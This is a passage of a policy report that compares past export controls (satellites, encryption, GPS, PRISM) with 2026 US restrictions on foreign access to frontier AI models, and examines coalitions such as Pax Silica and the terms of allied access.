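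The ITAR-free satellites did not last either. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004, according to The Space Review, but this was before the first revenue from an ITAR-free satellite, which Hoffner dates to April 2005. By 2013 Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had given up the product line. The State Department also found that the most profitable ITAR-free model had always contained American parts, because some US suppliers had not obtained export licences.

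The United States removed most commercial satellites from its munitions list in November 2014 but kept the ban on sales to China. Hoffner thinks keeping the ban made the reform politically possible.

### GPS: a service with an off switch

GPS resembles a hosted AI model more closely than exported satellites or encryption programs do, because the US military runs the system and everyone else only receives its signal. Until May 2000 the military used a kind of capability tiering, giving authorised users precise positions while deliberately making the civilian signal less accurate, so an ordinary receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres.

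China launched its first BeiDou navigation satellite in 2000, and Europe's first Galileo test satellites followed within a few years. Hoffner cites both systems as evidence that China and Europe would have developed their space industries regardless of American export rules. Both wanted jobs, technology that other industries could use, and national security. Because security was one motive, the fear of losing access to GPS probably played some part, but it is unclear how much it mattered compared with the other motives.

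Europe approved its Galileo satellite navigation system in 2002, after the United States had stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. Europe still had a reason to want its own system because the US military controlled GPS. Countries could likewise still want their own AI models, because restoring access to Fable 5 did not limit the US government's power to cut it off again.

The new systems ended the American monopoly on satellite navigation without replacing GPS. In 2004 the United States and the EU agreed to make their civilian signals compatible, and ordinary phones now use several systems together. The United States therefore kept a large role in the technical standards, but it can no longer leave most users without a signal by switching off GPS.

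### PRISM: lost trust without a cut-off

In June 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden about PRISM, a National Security Agency programme that collected international internet communications. One slide showed the logos of several American internet companies. Kerry, then acting commerce secretary, recalls that the first story wrongly described the agency as tapping directly into the companies' central servers, which made the surveillance seem almost unlimited.

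Kerry expected a catastrophe for American companies abroad. The discussion had been entirely about national security, and he pressed the White House to consider the commercial damage. Some foreign customers looked for European providers or data centres in Europe. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called for a "European internet". American companies began to publish transparency reports, which showed that they received a modest number of intelligence requests.

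His account is better evidence of the political reaction than of lost business, because he gives no figure for lost sales and was arguing for the companies' interests at the time. He also accepts that social media and the power of large platforms added to Europe's hostility. The losses, whatever their size, did not end Europe's reliance on American technology, which Chicago Policy Review described in 2026 as a strategic dependence.

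The disclosures had a clearer effect on rules. Each time the EU's highest court struck down a data-transfer agreement, the EU and the United States had to negotiate a new one, and the court is now reviewing the third. The United States also began talks with other countries on norms for government access to data. Europeans kept using American services but gained more say over how those services handled their data. A country can therefore lose influence over rules even if its customers don't switch suppliers.

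### The cases compared

| Case | What was restricted, and from whom | Substitutes | Market share | Standards | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–94 | Strategic goods, from communist countries | Some, in neutral and newly industrialised countries | No good figures; US companies suffered more from unilateral controls | Some non-members adopted similar export controls | US aid, fear of the Soviet Union, isolated communist economies |
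| Encryption, 1990s | Strong encryption, from nearly all foreigners | Few integrated products in 1996; 805 products of all kinds by 1999 | Losses uncertain by a factor of over 100 | A US agency still chose the main standard | Growth of the internet |
| Satellites, 1999–2014 | Satellites and parts, from allies too | European models, some with hidden US parts | 63% to 41%, then 69% | No clear evidence of a change | Dot-com crash, delay between order and launch |
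| GPS | Precise signal, from civilians until 2000 | Galileo and BeiDou, after many years | GPS lost its monopoly but not its users | The US and EU agreed on compatible signals | Jobs, industrial policy, military independence |
| PRISM, 2013 | Nothing | European cloud providers | No reliable figure; Europe still depends on US technology | The EU gained influence over data rules | Distrust of large platforms |

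### What carries over to hosted AI models?

Of the problems with earlier export controls, uncertainty about the rules applies most directly to AI models. Encryption companies often could not find out why officials had refused a licence, because the reasons were sometimes secret, and they had no independent body to appeal to. Some foreign customers stopped asking American companies for bids. Refusals can be rare even when the process deters people. In the 2000 fiscal year, after the rules had loosened, the government denied only nine of 1,094 applications for encryption exports. A foreign bank left out of the GPT-5.6 preview had as little information about the reasons as the encryption companies did.

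Like earlier technologies, AI systems can also depend on foreign suppliers in ways that are easy to miss. A single American part could bring a European satellite under American rules, and a sovereign data centre may depend on American chips or an American operator. A government that pays extra for an "American-free" AI system would have to check every layer of it, including who installs the updates.

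Earlier export restrictions offer little precedent for cutting off a technology instantly. Washington could not switch off an encryption program that a customer had already installed, and new rules mostly affected future purchases. Customers could look for another supplier while the old product kept working. When a provider cuts off a hosted model, the customer needs a replacement that day. GPS is the closest precedent. It led China and Europe to build complete satellite navigation systems of their own, but they had years to do so while GPS kept working.

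Access to a hosted model can also be restored quickly. The June order lasted 18 days, while commercial satellites spent more than 15 years on the munitions list. The older evidence that controls encourage foreign competitors comes from restrictions that stayed in force for years, so it is a poor guide to the effect of one short cut-off and a better guide to the effect of a standing rule that would keep allies one model generation behind.

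Fast product turnover should make lost customers easier to win back. A satellite may operate for 15 years, so a manufacturer that loses an order may wait a long time for another chance. AI developers release new models every few months, and many customers can switch easily. Switching is harder for a customer that has built its work around one product. The National Research Council observed this with business software in the 1990s, when companies found it hard to replace a system that their existing files and programs depended on. A tax office with hundreds of AI agents designed and tested for one model could have the same problem.

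Delays also matter more when products are replaced quickly. Some satellite customers had to wait an extra six months for an export licence, which was tolerable for equipment that takes years to build. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, so an ally that waited six months for an American model might by then be able to download one that is just as good.

Building a substitute is much harder for AI than it was for encryption. A small team could write an encryption program from published methods, which helps explain why 35 countries had encryption products by 1999. Far fewer countries can afford to train a frontier model, so most countries that want protection from an American cut-off will have to rely on the few companies that publish their models' weights.

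## Which coalitions are writing AI rules, and does access hold them together?

On 25 June 2026, the European Union signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Nine more governments joined at the same summit. Washington's controls on Anthropic's models were still in force, barring all these signatories' citizens from two of the best American models. Access to models is therefore unlikely to be the main thing holding this coalition together.

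Few of the AI coalitions write rules in the strict sense. Most of what their members have signed since late 2025 is non-binding, and much of it covers chips, minerals and ports rather than how companies should test or deploy models.

### Pax Silica's promise of access

Seven countries launched Pax Silica in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, describes the group's purpose as securing the supply chains that AI depends on.

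The signatories of the short *Pax Silica Declaration* agree to encourage partnerships across the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy through chips and data centres to "frontier foundation models". They want to reduce excessive dependencies and respond to dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices). They also see a need to cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technology. The declaration does not require model testing or incident reporting.

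The declaration has one sentence on access, which commits the signatories only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. It does not define a trusted partner, require notice before access is cut off or offer a remedy afterwards. Two days after the founding summit, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called the whole text non-binding.

The promise still marked a change of policy. In a March analysis of India's decision to join, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called it a reversal of the 2025 diffusion rule, because Washington was now offering partners the full AI stack and had not yet attached licensing requirements. But in June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and the declaration contained no provision that members could invoke against this requirement.

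### From seven signatories to about 25

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were the eighth and ninth signatories (Hudson Institute, 2026), and India had joined by March. The largest group joined at the June summit in Washington. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU, which brought the total to 24.

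Other counts differ slightly. Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, while ITIF counted 25 signatories in August. Part of the difference probably comes from whether the EU is one of the 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, so some counts leave it out.

The Netherlands matters more than most new members because the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. The country took part in talks on the founding day, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, but did not sign for another six months. Canada and Mexico are outside the coalition, which Bean reports as a common criticism. Critics also call Pax Silica unfocused and centred on the United States, though Bean still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

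Members have so far received little that could count as access to AI. At the June summit, American officials announced a workforce programme with Stanford University and a platform called Pax Pass to help valuable AI goods move between countries, according to IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The State Department says it intends to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) found no record of how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

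The most developed project is a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically, rate their risk with AI and speed up customs for qualifying shippers. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but its public funding notice listed a programme total of $0, and by mid-November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract. If the system works, the first benefit of being trusted under Pax Silica will be faster customs clearance for chips and minerals.

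The coalition also faces public opposition. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested in November against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). A government that can sign a one-page declaration without much trouble at home may still struggle to provide the land and power that a large project needs.

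### Thirty-five signatures for lighter regulation

The Pax Silica text closest to an AI norm is a separate statement that came out of the June summit. Officials and analysts have variously called it the Declaration on AI Opportunity, the AI Opportunity Statement and the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. The United States and 34 other countries signed it. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. ITIF adds that it focuses on expanding access to AI and encouraging its development and use.

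This was a diplomatic success for Washington, because 34 governments endorsed its general view of regulation, along with wider access to AI, two weeks after it had cut off their citizens. They had probably agreed to sign before 12 June, since governments rarely clear such texts in a fortnight. So the signatures show that the cut-off did not make these governments back out, though they may still have minded it.

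The statement also required little of its signatories. A joint statement does not change a country's law, and a government can call almost any AI policy pro-growth. To find out whether the statement has influenced rules, researchers would have to follow the signatories' draft AI laws over the next few years and compare them with drafts in similar countries that did not sign.

### The San Francisco Declaration has ten signatories

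On 15 November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department's release lists the United States and nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the same countries. Some reports give eight partners, probably because of headlines such as Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which counts India separately.

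The seven founders and the three countries that joined by March agreed to protect two kinds of assets. "Sensitive technologies" include software, materials, components and knowledge that could give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. Model weights seem to fit the first category.

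The signatories also proposed five working groups on innovation policy, the use of AI in major industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. They have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or on binding export controls against China, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

The founding text was partly an offer to share technology. The November text also mentions mutually beneficial access, but most of it is about keeping technology away from others. This could still be useful to partners. In July an Emirati official asked for a role in setting controls on AI, and the Emirates could press for one in a working group on security. If the group ever drafts a common list, members would help decide what the coalition restricts, which none of them could do in June.

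Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign later that week, according to a Financial Times report that 凤凰网 cites. Some EU members worried that the American rules were too broad and might limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. Ten days after the signing, a Chinese state newspaper still described the signatories as the United States and nine others, which is a weak sign that the Europeans had not yet signed.

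### China's organisation and its objection to closed circles

In Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan on the same occasion. The plan favours working through the United Nations and existing standards bodies, open-source technology, and help for developing countries. President Xi Jinping promoted the organisation again at that year's summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions.

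A year later the proposal had become an agreement, which Tanner and colleagues report 29 countries signed at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The organisation is provisionally based in Shanghai, and Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation. Xi promoted China's commitment to wider access to AI in a speech at the conference, and Reuters read the speech as a bid to lead a new global AI order.

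China therefore has a signed founding agreement but not yet a working organisation, and the benefits for members are still vague. At the same conference, China's planning agency published a collection of AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security. A state research institute had also invited organisations worldwide to pool their tests for AI models at a UN meeting in Geneva that month. If many developing countries came to rely on a shared set of tests coordinated by a Chinese institute, China would gain influence over deployment standards without a vote in any committee.

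The organisation cannot easily use models to reward its members, because anyone can already download the leading Chinese open-weight models, including people in Pax Silica countries. China's draft export controls could give Beijing some power over future releases, but for now access does not depend on membership.

Beijing uses this openness to argue against the American coalition. The day after the San Francisco signing, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. A commentary in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), accused the ten countries of politicising and blockading the supply chain.

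The criticism has some force for countries outside the ten that want American technology. But the June cut-off, the best example of exclusion, had nothing to do with Pax Silica and excluded members and non-members alike. China's draft catalogue would also ban or restrict some AI exports regardless of who belongs to its new organisation.

### The G7 and the testing institutes

The G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June, in the first week of the cut-off. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to lunch with them. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. In it they called for AI systems that suit a user's age, joint measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and compatible rules across advanced economies instead of isolated national ones.

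These are political commitments that each country has to turn into law itself. The leaders also discussed supply chains and sharing information about incidents, but did not mention in their texts the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's scheme for companies to report how they manage AI risks. Officials had updated its reporting framework only a month earlier. The trusted-partners idea also led to no published terms.

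Six of the seven leaders represented people who had just lost access to Fable 5, and they still agreed with the American president on protecting children. They would probably have agreed on that anyway, so their agreement is little evidence of how they would respond to an American proposal that their own companies or voters opposed.

Government institutes that test AI models have a separate network. Its ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Members compare methods and run tests together, which could influence deployment standards.

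Institutes in the network get early access to models through agreements with developers, not from the network itself. CAISI, the American institute, agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 to test their models before release, and made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the review system in Executive Order 14409 will connect to this work or run separately. If American officials do their most important tests in a classified programme, foreign institutes may see less of the results.

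The two best-known institutes, the British and the American, kept working together after Washington barred British citizens from Mythos 5. In July, a few weeks after the cut-off, they published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Specialists who have worked together for years may well keep cooperating during a dispute that embarrasses their ministers.

### The United Nations

The UN has the widest membership of these coalitions but the least influence over its members. It invited all 193 member states to the first meeting of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had also created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from every UN region. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel.

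The panel's first report argues that countries are divided by their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as by their access to the technology. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. A country with full access to Fable 5 might still have no one who could test it and no say in what Anthropic builds next.

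The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The dialogue produced more disagreement about priorities. In more than 1,500 written submissions collected before the meeting, governments ranked building up countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, though he has no power to provide it. American partners lacked a similar guarantee in June.

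The American speaker, a White House adviser, stressed adoption and economic growth, and the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. Some experts at a later meeting organised by the Brookings Institution thought the Geneva session had given developing countries their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

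| Group | Members | Main commitment | Legal force | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica founding declaration | 24 or 25 signatories | Cooperate on AI supply chains | Non-binding | Promise to try |
| AI Opportunity statement | 35 countries | Prefer growth to strict regulation | Joint statement | General aim of wider access |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 countries | Protect technology and infrastructure | No common control list | General reference to mutual benefit |
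| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | Set up a body for AI cooperation | Founding agreement | Chinese open weights do not require membership |
| G7 at Evian | 7 countries | Protect children online, among others | Political commitment | Trusted partners discussed |
| Network of testing institutes | 10 at its launch | Compare and share tests | Voluntary | Separate agreements with developers |
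| UN dialogue and panel | 193 countries | Discuss AI and collect evidence | No binding rules | Appeal by the secretary-general |

### Membership did not protect access

Pax Silica members kept no access to American models in June, so aligning with Washington gave them no advantage over other countries. Japanese engineers, whose government had signed the Pax Silica declaration, lost access to Fable 5 at the same moment as Brazilian engineers.

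Countries did not need to belong to Pax Silica to get access either. Canada is not a member, but its government had Mythos before the order and lost it at the same time as the members did.

The EU offers the strongest evidence of a link between signing and access, because it signed on 25 June and its cybersecurity agency had Mythos 5 by September. But its talks with Anthropic had begun about two months before it signed. Signing may have created goodwill in Washington, but there is no sign that Anthropic or American officials made it a condition of access.

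The question is harder to answer at company level because Anthropic did not name the countries where its Glasswing partners are based. If it did, researchers could check whether organisations in Pax Silica countries were more likely to be chosen than similar ones elsewhere. They would have to account for the concentration of large software companies and banks in rich countries, which are also more likely to be American allies.

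### Did any rules change after the cut-off?

The EU did change its AI Act that summer, delaying by 16 months the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, more than six months before the order and a month before Pax Silica existed, and companies in Europe had lobbied for it. The fact that the delay came within weeks of the cut-off and the EU's signature is therefore weak evidence of American leverage.

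The EU went ahead with other duties that American officials might have liked it to drop. The Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August, five weeks after the EU joined Pax Silica. The Commission had also refused on 1 July to bargain over EU laws. These events suggest that neither losing access nor joining the coalition changed European regulation much.

Recorded votes would be a better test than signatures, because a government that votes has to choose between positions in public. The review of the UN's Global Digital Compact in May 2027 may provide such votes. Researchers could compare how Pax Silica members voted on AI resolutions before and after joining. The ten countries that joined in June 2026 would be especially useful to study, because they lost access, regained it and joined the coalition within three weeks. But if their votes changed, it would be hard to say which of the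 three events was responsible.

### Durable alliance or hedging?

Many Pax Silica members belong to other groups or are building alternatives to American models. For most of them, the alternative came first:

| Pax Silica member | Other groups | Alternative | Began before it joined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Institutes' network, UN-linked AI commission | SEA-LION, partly built on Alibaba's Qwen | Yes |
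| United Arab Emirates | None of those above | K2-Think, built on Qwen | Yes |
| India | Guest at Evian | Sarvam and other domestic models | Yes |
| South Korea | Institutes' network, guest at Evian | A.X K1 | Yes |
| European Union | G7 meetings, institutes' network | Technological Sovereignty Package | Yes, by 22 days |
| United Kingdom | G7, institutes' network | Industry's planned sovereign model | No |

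The commission in Singapore's row is the AI for Good Global Commission, which brings together heads of government, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Kazakhstan is also a member and joined Pax Silica the same summer. El Salvador's ambassador was co-chairing the UN dialogue less than two weeks after her country joined the American coalition. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Chile also belong to APEC, and China hosted APEC's AI meetings in July.

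The UN and APEC include nearly everyone who matters in their fields, so this overlap does not amount to disloyalty. Signing both the Pax Silica declaration and the agreement on China's new organisation would be stronger evidence of it. Tanner and colleagues report how many countries signed the Chinese agreement but do not name them, so it is not possible to tell from their count how many signed both.

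The main evidence that the alliance can last is that all nine of Washington's partners in San Francisco signed a more detailed text in November, after losing access to the Anthropic models in June. They could have stayed away without serious consequences. The countries also share interests that have little to do with models. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that the designs for a chip, the machines that make it and the ports that ship it may all be in different countries. The United States needs Dutch machines and Asian factories, so it and its partners depend on each other. A coalition with these ties could survive several more disputes about access to models.

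The members have given up little, which supports the view that they are hedging. The Emirates signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology while, according to Carnegie, working increasingly with China on AI. Carnegie also reports American concern about India's growing dependence on Chinese technology. The EU joined three weeks after proposing its plan for technological sovereignty, and CADE's *EU joins Pax Silica declaration on AI and chip supply chains* describes reducing strategic dependencies as an aim of both. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a way to make supply chains more secure and create opportunities for European business. A government with those aims would want both American partners and European alternatives.

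The two readings mostly describe the same behaviour. A government can want a lasting alliance with the United States and still keep a model that Washington cannot switch off, just as members of a military alliance keep their own armies. Joining the coalition might make a cut-off less likely by giving the government a place to complain, and a domestic model would limit the damage if one happened.

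A more demanding membership requirement would show whether these governments are committed to the alliance or hedging. Suppose the working group on security asked members to keep Chinese models out of government systems. Singapore would have to rebuild part of its national AI programme, and the Emirates would have to replace the base model of K2-Think. If they agreed, the alliance reading would look much stronger. If they refused, or signed but quietly kept using Chinese models, they were hedging. Washington would also have to decide what to offer in return, and guaranteed access to the best American models is one of the few things it has that these governments have already requested.

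## Can a country restrict its best models and keep its allies?

Allies want guaranteed access to the best American models because Washington can now withdraw those models without notice. But a guarantee could prevent Washington from stopping foreign use of a dangerous model within hours, which its officials want to be able to do. Whether the two sides can agree depends on how much freedom to withdraw models American security requires.

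### The security case

The strongest reason to restrict the best models is that they can find flaws in computer systems that attackers could exploit. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that, during a government test, Anthropic's Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours. A provider often cannot tell defenders from attackers, because both ask the model to look for flaws in a program. If only vetted organisations can use the model, defenders have some time to repair their software before attackers get an equally good tool.

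America's closest allies share the worry. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), from the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), warned on 22 June that frontier models would transform cyberattack and defence within months. That day, the US Commerce Department was still barring citizens of the four allies from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Agreement about the danger does not settle who should lose access, and it gives no reason to treat a British power company like a Chinese one.

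Officials also fear copying through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Guarding the weights doesn't stop this, because distillation needs only the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Next Web. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly match, so a provider that checked accounts one at a time might not notice the copying.

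The White House took up the accusation in April, when its science office sent federal agencies a memo warning of industrial-scale Chinese campaigns to steal US AI models (Defense One, *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, conceded that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). In June a presidential memo directed the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to work with companies on protecting their models (Government Executive, 2026). In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Fable. Kratsios defended ordinary distillation at the same time, because developers use it to make smaller and cheaper models (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

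It is unclear how much Chinese companies gain from copying models through distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an essay in favour of sanctions against these companies, acknowledges that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one company's work. Distillation is also a better argument for vetting customers than for excluding countries. People who open thousands of fake accounts will also lie about their nationality, but they would struggle to pose as one of the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing.

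A partner country can also pass on capabilities unintentionally. Copying campaigns depend on proxy accounts and other middlemen, and Just Security argues that Washington will need foreign governments' help to break up the networks outside China. Every country with access adds users whom American officials cannot supervise. CEPA mentions reports that China has already gained access to Mythos. This risk is a good reason to favour partners with strict controls and to stay on good terms with them, since American investigators can't raid offices abroad.

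Restricting models can also give a country bargaining power. CEPA traces the new policy partly to disappointment with chip controls, because China found other ways to get computing power and allies were reluctant to enforce them. Models gave Washington something else to withhold, and Stanciuc says this gave Trump unusual leverage as he arrived at July's NATO summit in Ankara.

Just Security explains that giving the president discretion over sanctions helps in a dispute with Chinese developers, because the president can delay them, attach conditions or drop them in return for better behaviour. If the law made sanctions automatic, the president could not offer these concessions. This reasoning is sound for an opponent whose conduct Washington wants to change, but for an ally that has done nothing wrong, the same discretion is only a risk.

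### Selling widely below the frontier

A country could withhold its top models and still sell nearly everything else. Chicago Policy Review predicts that the United States will do this, giving broad access to models below the frontier and increasingly selective access to those above it. Foreign customers would keep buying American chips, cloud services and ordinary models. Their spending would help pay for the next generation of models, and their engineers would keep working with American tools and formats. Washington would lose little influence over everyday AI while keeping control of the few systems it worries about most.

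Jake Sotiriadis, a retired US Air Force intelligence officer, reaches a similar position in *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that American leadership depends on distributing models as well as having the most capable ones. He therefore opposes both releasing every advanced capability and restricting models so tightly that the United States looks like an unreliable supplier.

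Fighter aircraft are a precedent. Congress barred exports of the F-22, for years the most advanced American fighter, but allies such as Britain, Norway and Japan bought the F-35. They stayed allies, and their air forces came to depend on American parts and software. Chicago Policy Review compares AI models with defence exports but calls the comparison rough, because a hosted model can change after delivery.

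Another difference, the availability of free alternatives, matters more for allies' choices. No free aircraft came close to the F-22, but an ally can download Kimi, which is only about three months behind the frontier. If Washington gave an ally its ordinary models six months late, the ally would be better off with Kimi. The second-best tier has to stay ahead of the free alternatives, so Washington can delay it by only weeks or a few months, whereas the F-22 was never exported.

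### When leverage works

American leverage rests on the two conditions that Chicago Policy Review names, a large lead and credible terms. A little algebra shows how they interact. Let *g* be the yearly advantage of the restricted model over the best alternative, as in the break-even model, and *c* the yearly cost of doing what Washington asks, such as replacing Chinese equipment. Let *k* be a partner's chance of keeping access if it complies, and *r* its chance if it refuses. Complying pays when

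(*k* − *r*)*g* > *c*

With an invented cost of 6 a year, the results look like this:

| Situation | *g* | *k* | *r* | (*k* − *r*)*g* | Does complying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lead, access depends on conduct | 20 | 95% | 15% | 16 | Yes |
| Clear lead, withdrawals are mostly arbitrary | 20 | 70% | 50% | 4 | No |
| Small lead, access depends on conduct | 5 | 95% | 15% | 4 | No |

An excellent model gives little leverage if good conduct barely affects who gets it. Leverage depends on the gap between *k* and *r*, so withdrawing access can strengthen or weaken the next threat. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, after warning that it would. Turkey kept the Russian system, but other buyers learned that breaking this rule could lose them the aircraft, which lowered *r*. The June 2026 order cut off every foreigner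 regardless of conduct, which lowered *k*.

Frequent threats tend to do the second kind of damage. A government that often threatens to withdraw models will eventually do so over matters the partner cannot control, such as a flaw in a safeguard or a quarrel between officials and a developer. Partners that expect this also pay for alternatives, which reduce *g* and remain in place after Washington stops making threats.

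Britain's experience in the autumn of 2026 shows that an ally's access to models can depend only loosely on its conduct. On 25 and 26 August, security ministers from the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney and committed to "enabling timely access to frontier models" (Australian Department of Home Affairs, *Five Country Ministerial 2026*, 2026). A month later, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's testers until American officials had reviewed them. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Britain had no publicly known part in the request or its withdrawal. A British official could reasonably conclude that *k* and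 *r* were about equal.

A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would respond by joining Pax Silica and working with American suppliers where they could, and would "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to the American models, so he has an interest in this being true, but his account fits what many of these governments have done.

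### Objections and replies

Critics complain most about secret criteria. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the unpublished August framework left allies unsure whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. About 100 organisations had early access by then. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) calls this an industrial policy without accountability, because nobody has published how an organisation qualifies. American companies were uncertain too, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America.

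More than 25 American groups, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the consumer organisation Public Citizen, have asked the White House to publish the framework. Another group, Protect Democracy, has sued for it. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* gives the best argument for refusing, which is that a published review would show skilled adversaries what officials check and what they miss. The administration has not made this argument in public. It seems to justify keeping the tests secret, but secrecy about the eligibility rules seems hard to justify, because officials can publish who qualifies, who decides and how long a decision takes without publishing any test. De Mooy points out that export rules have worked this way for decades. A company could look up the permitted length of an encryption key while the government's methods of assessment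 stayed classified.

Any workable guarantee of thirty days' notice has to allow immediate suspension in an emergency. If officials discover that a model helps people attack power stations, for example, the notice period gives attackers thirty days to use it. Trade disputes, policy changes and slow reviews do not justify the same exception, because a month's delay in those cases harms nobody. Officials would have to declare whether a case was an emergency. The June order was a poor example of one, since Anthropic found that weaker models could detect the same flaws.

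Foreign users cannot appeal American restrictions on AI models. De Mooy proposes that developers receive written reasons (with narrow redactions for security), a stated way to get the restriction lifted, and a review by another government authority. A government could extend the proposal to allied users. A defender of the current system could object that no foreigner has a right to an American product, and that courts are too slow and too open for secret evidence. Both points have some force, but an appeal doesn't need an open court. RUSI contrasts the American process with that of the EU's AI Office, which can also demand access to a model but does so under powers written into a public law.

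Finally, allies may compete for a place on the trusted list, as CEPA expects. This might benefit Washington, since countries that bid against each other offer more. Competition would make every partner's systems safer if access depended on securing data centres and reporting incidents. But if it depended on pleasing officials, a government might offer a trade concession or a friendly vote, and the losing bidders would have a reason to leave. Some allies have begun to cooperate instead. Teige (2026), in *Norway and Britain’s AI Pact*, reports that the two countries signed a statement of intent on 12 November to explore joint testing of AI and secure hosting for public services.

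### Designs for allied access

Several writers have proposed better rules, though for different purposes. Chicago Policy Review and Sotiriadis focus on allies, De Mooy on American developers and the public, and RUSI on common terms for everyone who needs access.

| Feature | Chicago Policy Review | Sotiriadis | De Mooy | RUSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Explain what determines each ally's level | Transparent rules for restriction | Public thresholds and eligibility rules | Shared criteria for reviews and trusted status |
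| Notice before withdrawal | Protection from abrupt withdrawal | Durable access | Prompt public notice with reasons | Not specified |
| Emergency-only revocation | Yes | Not specified | Restriction only under a stated legal power | Not specified |
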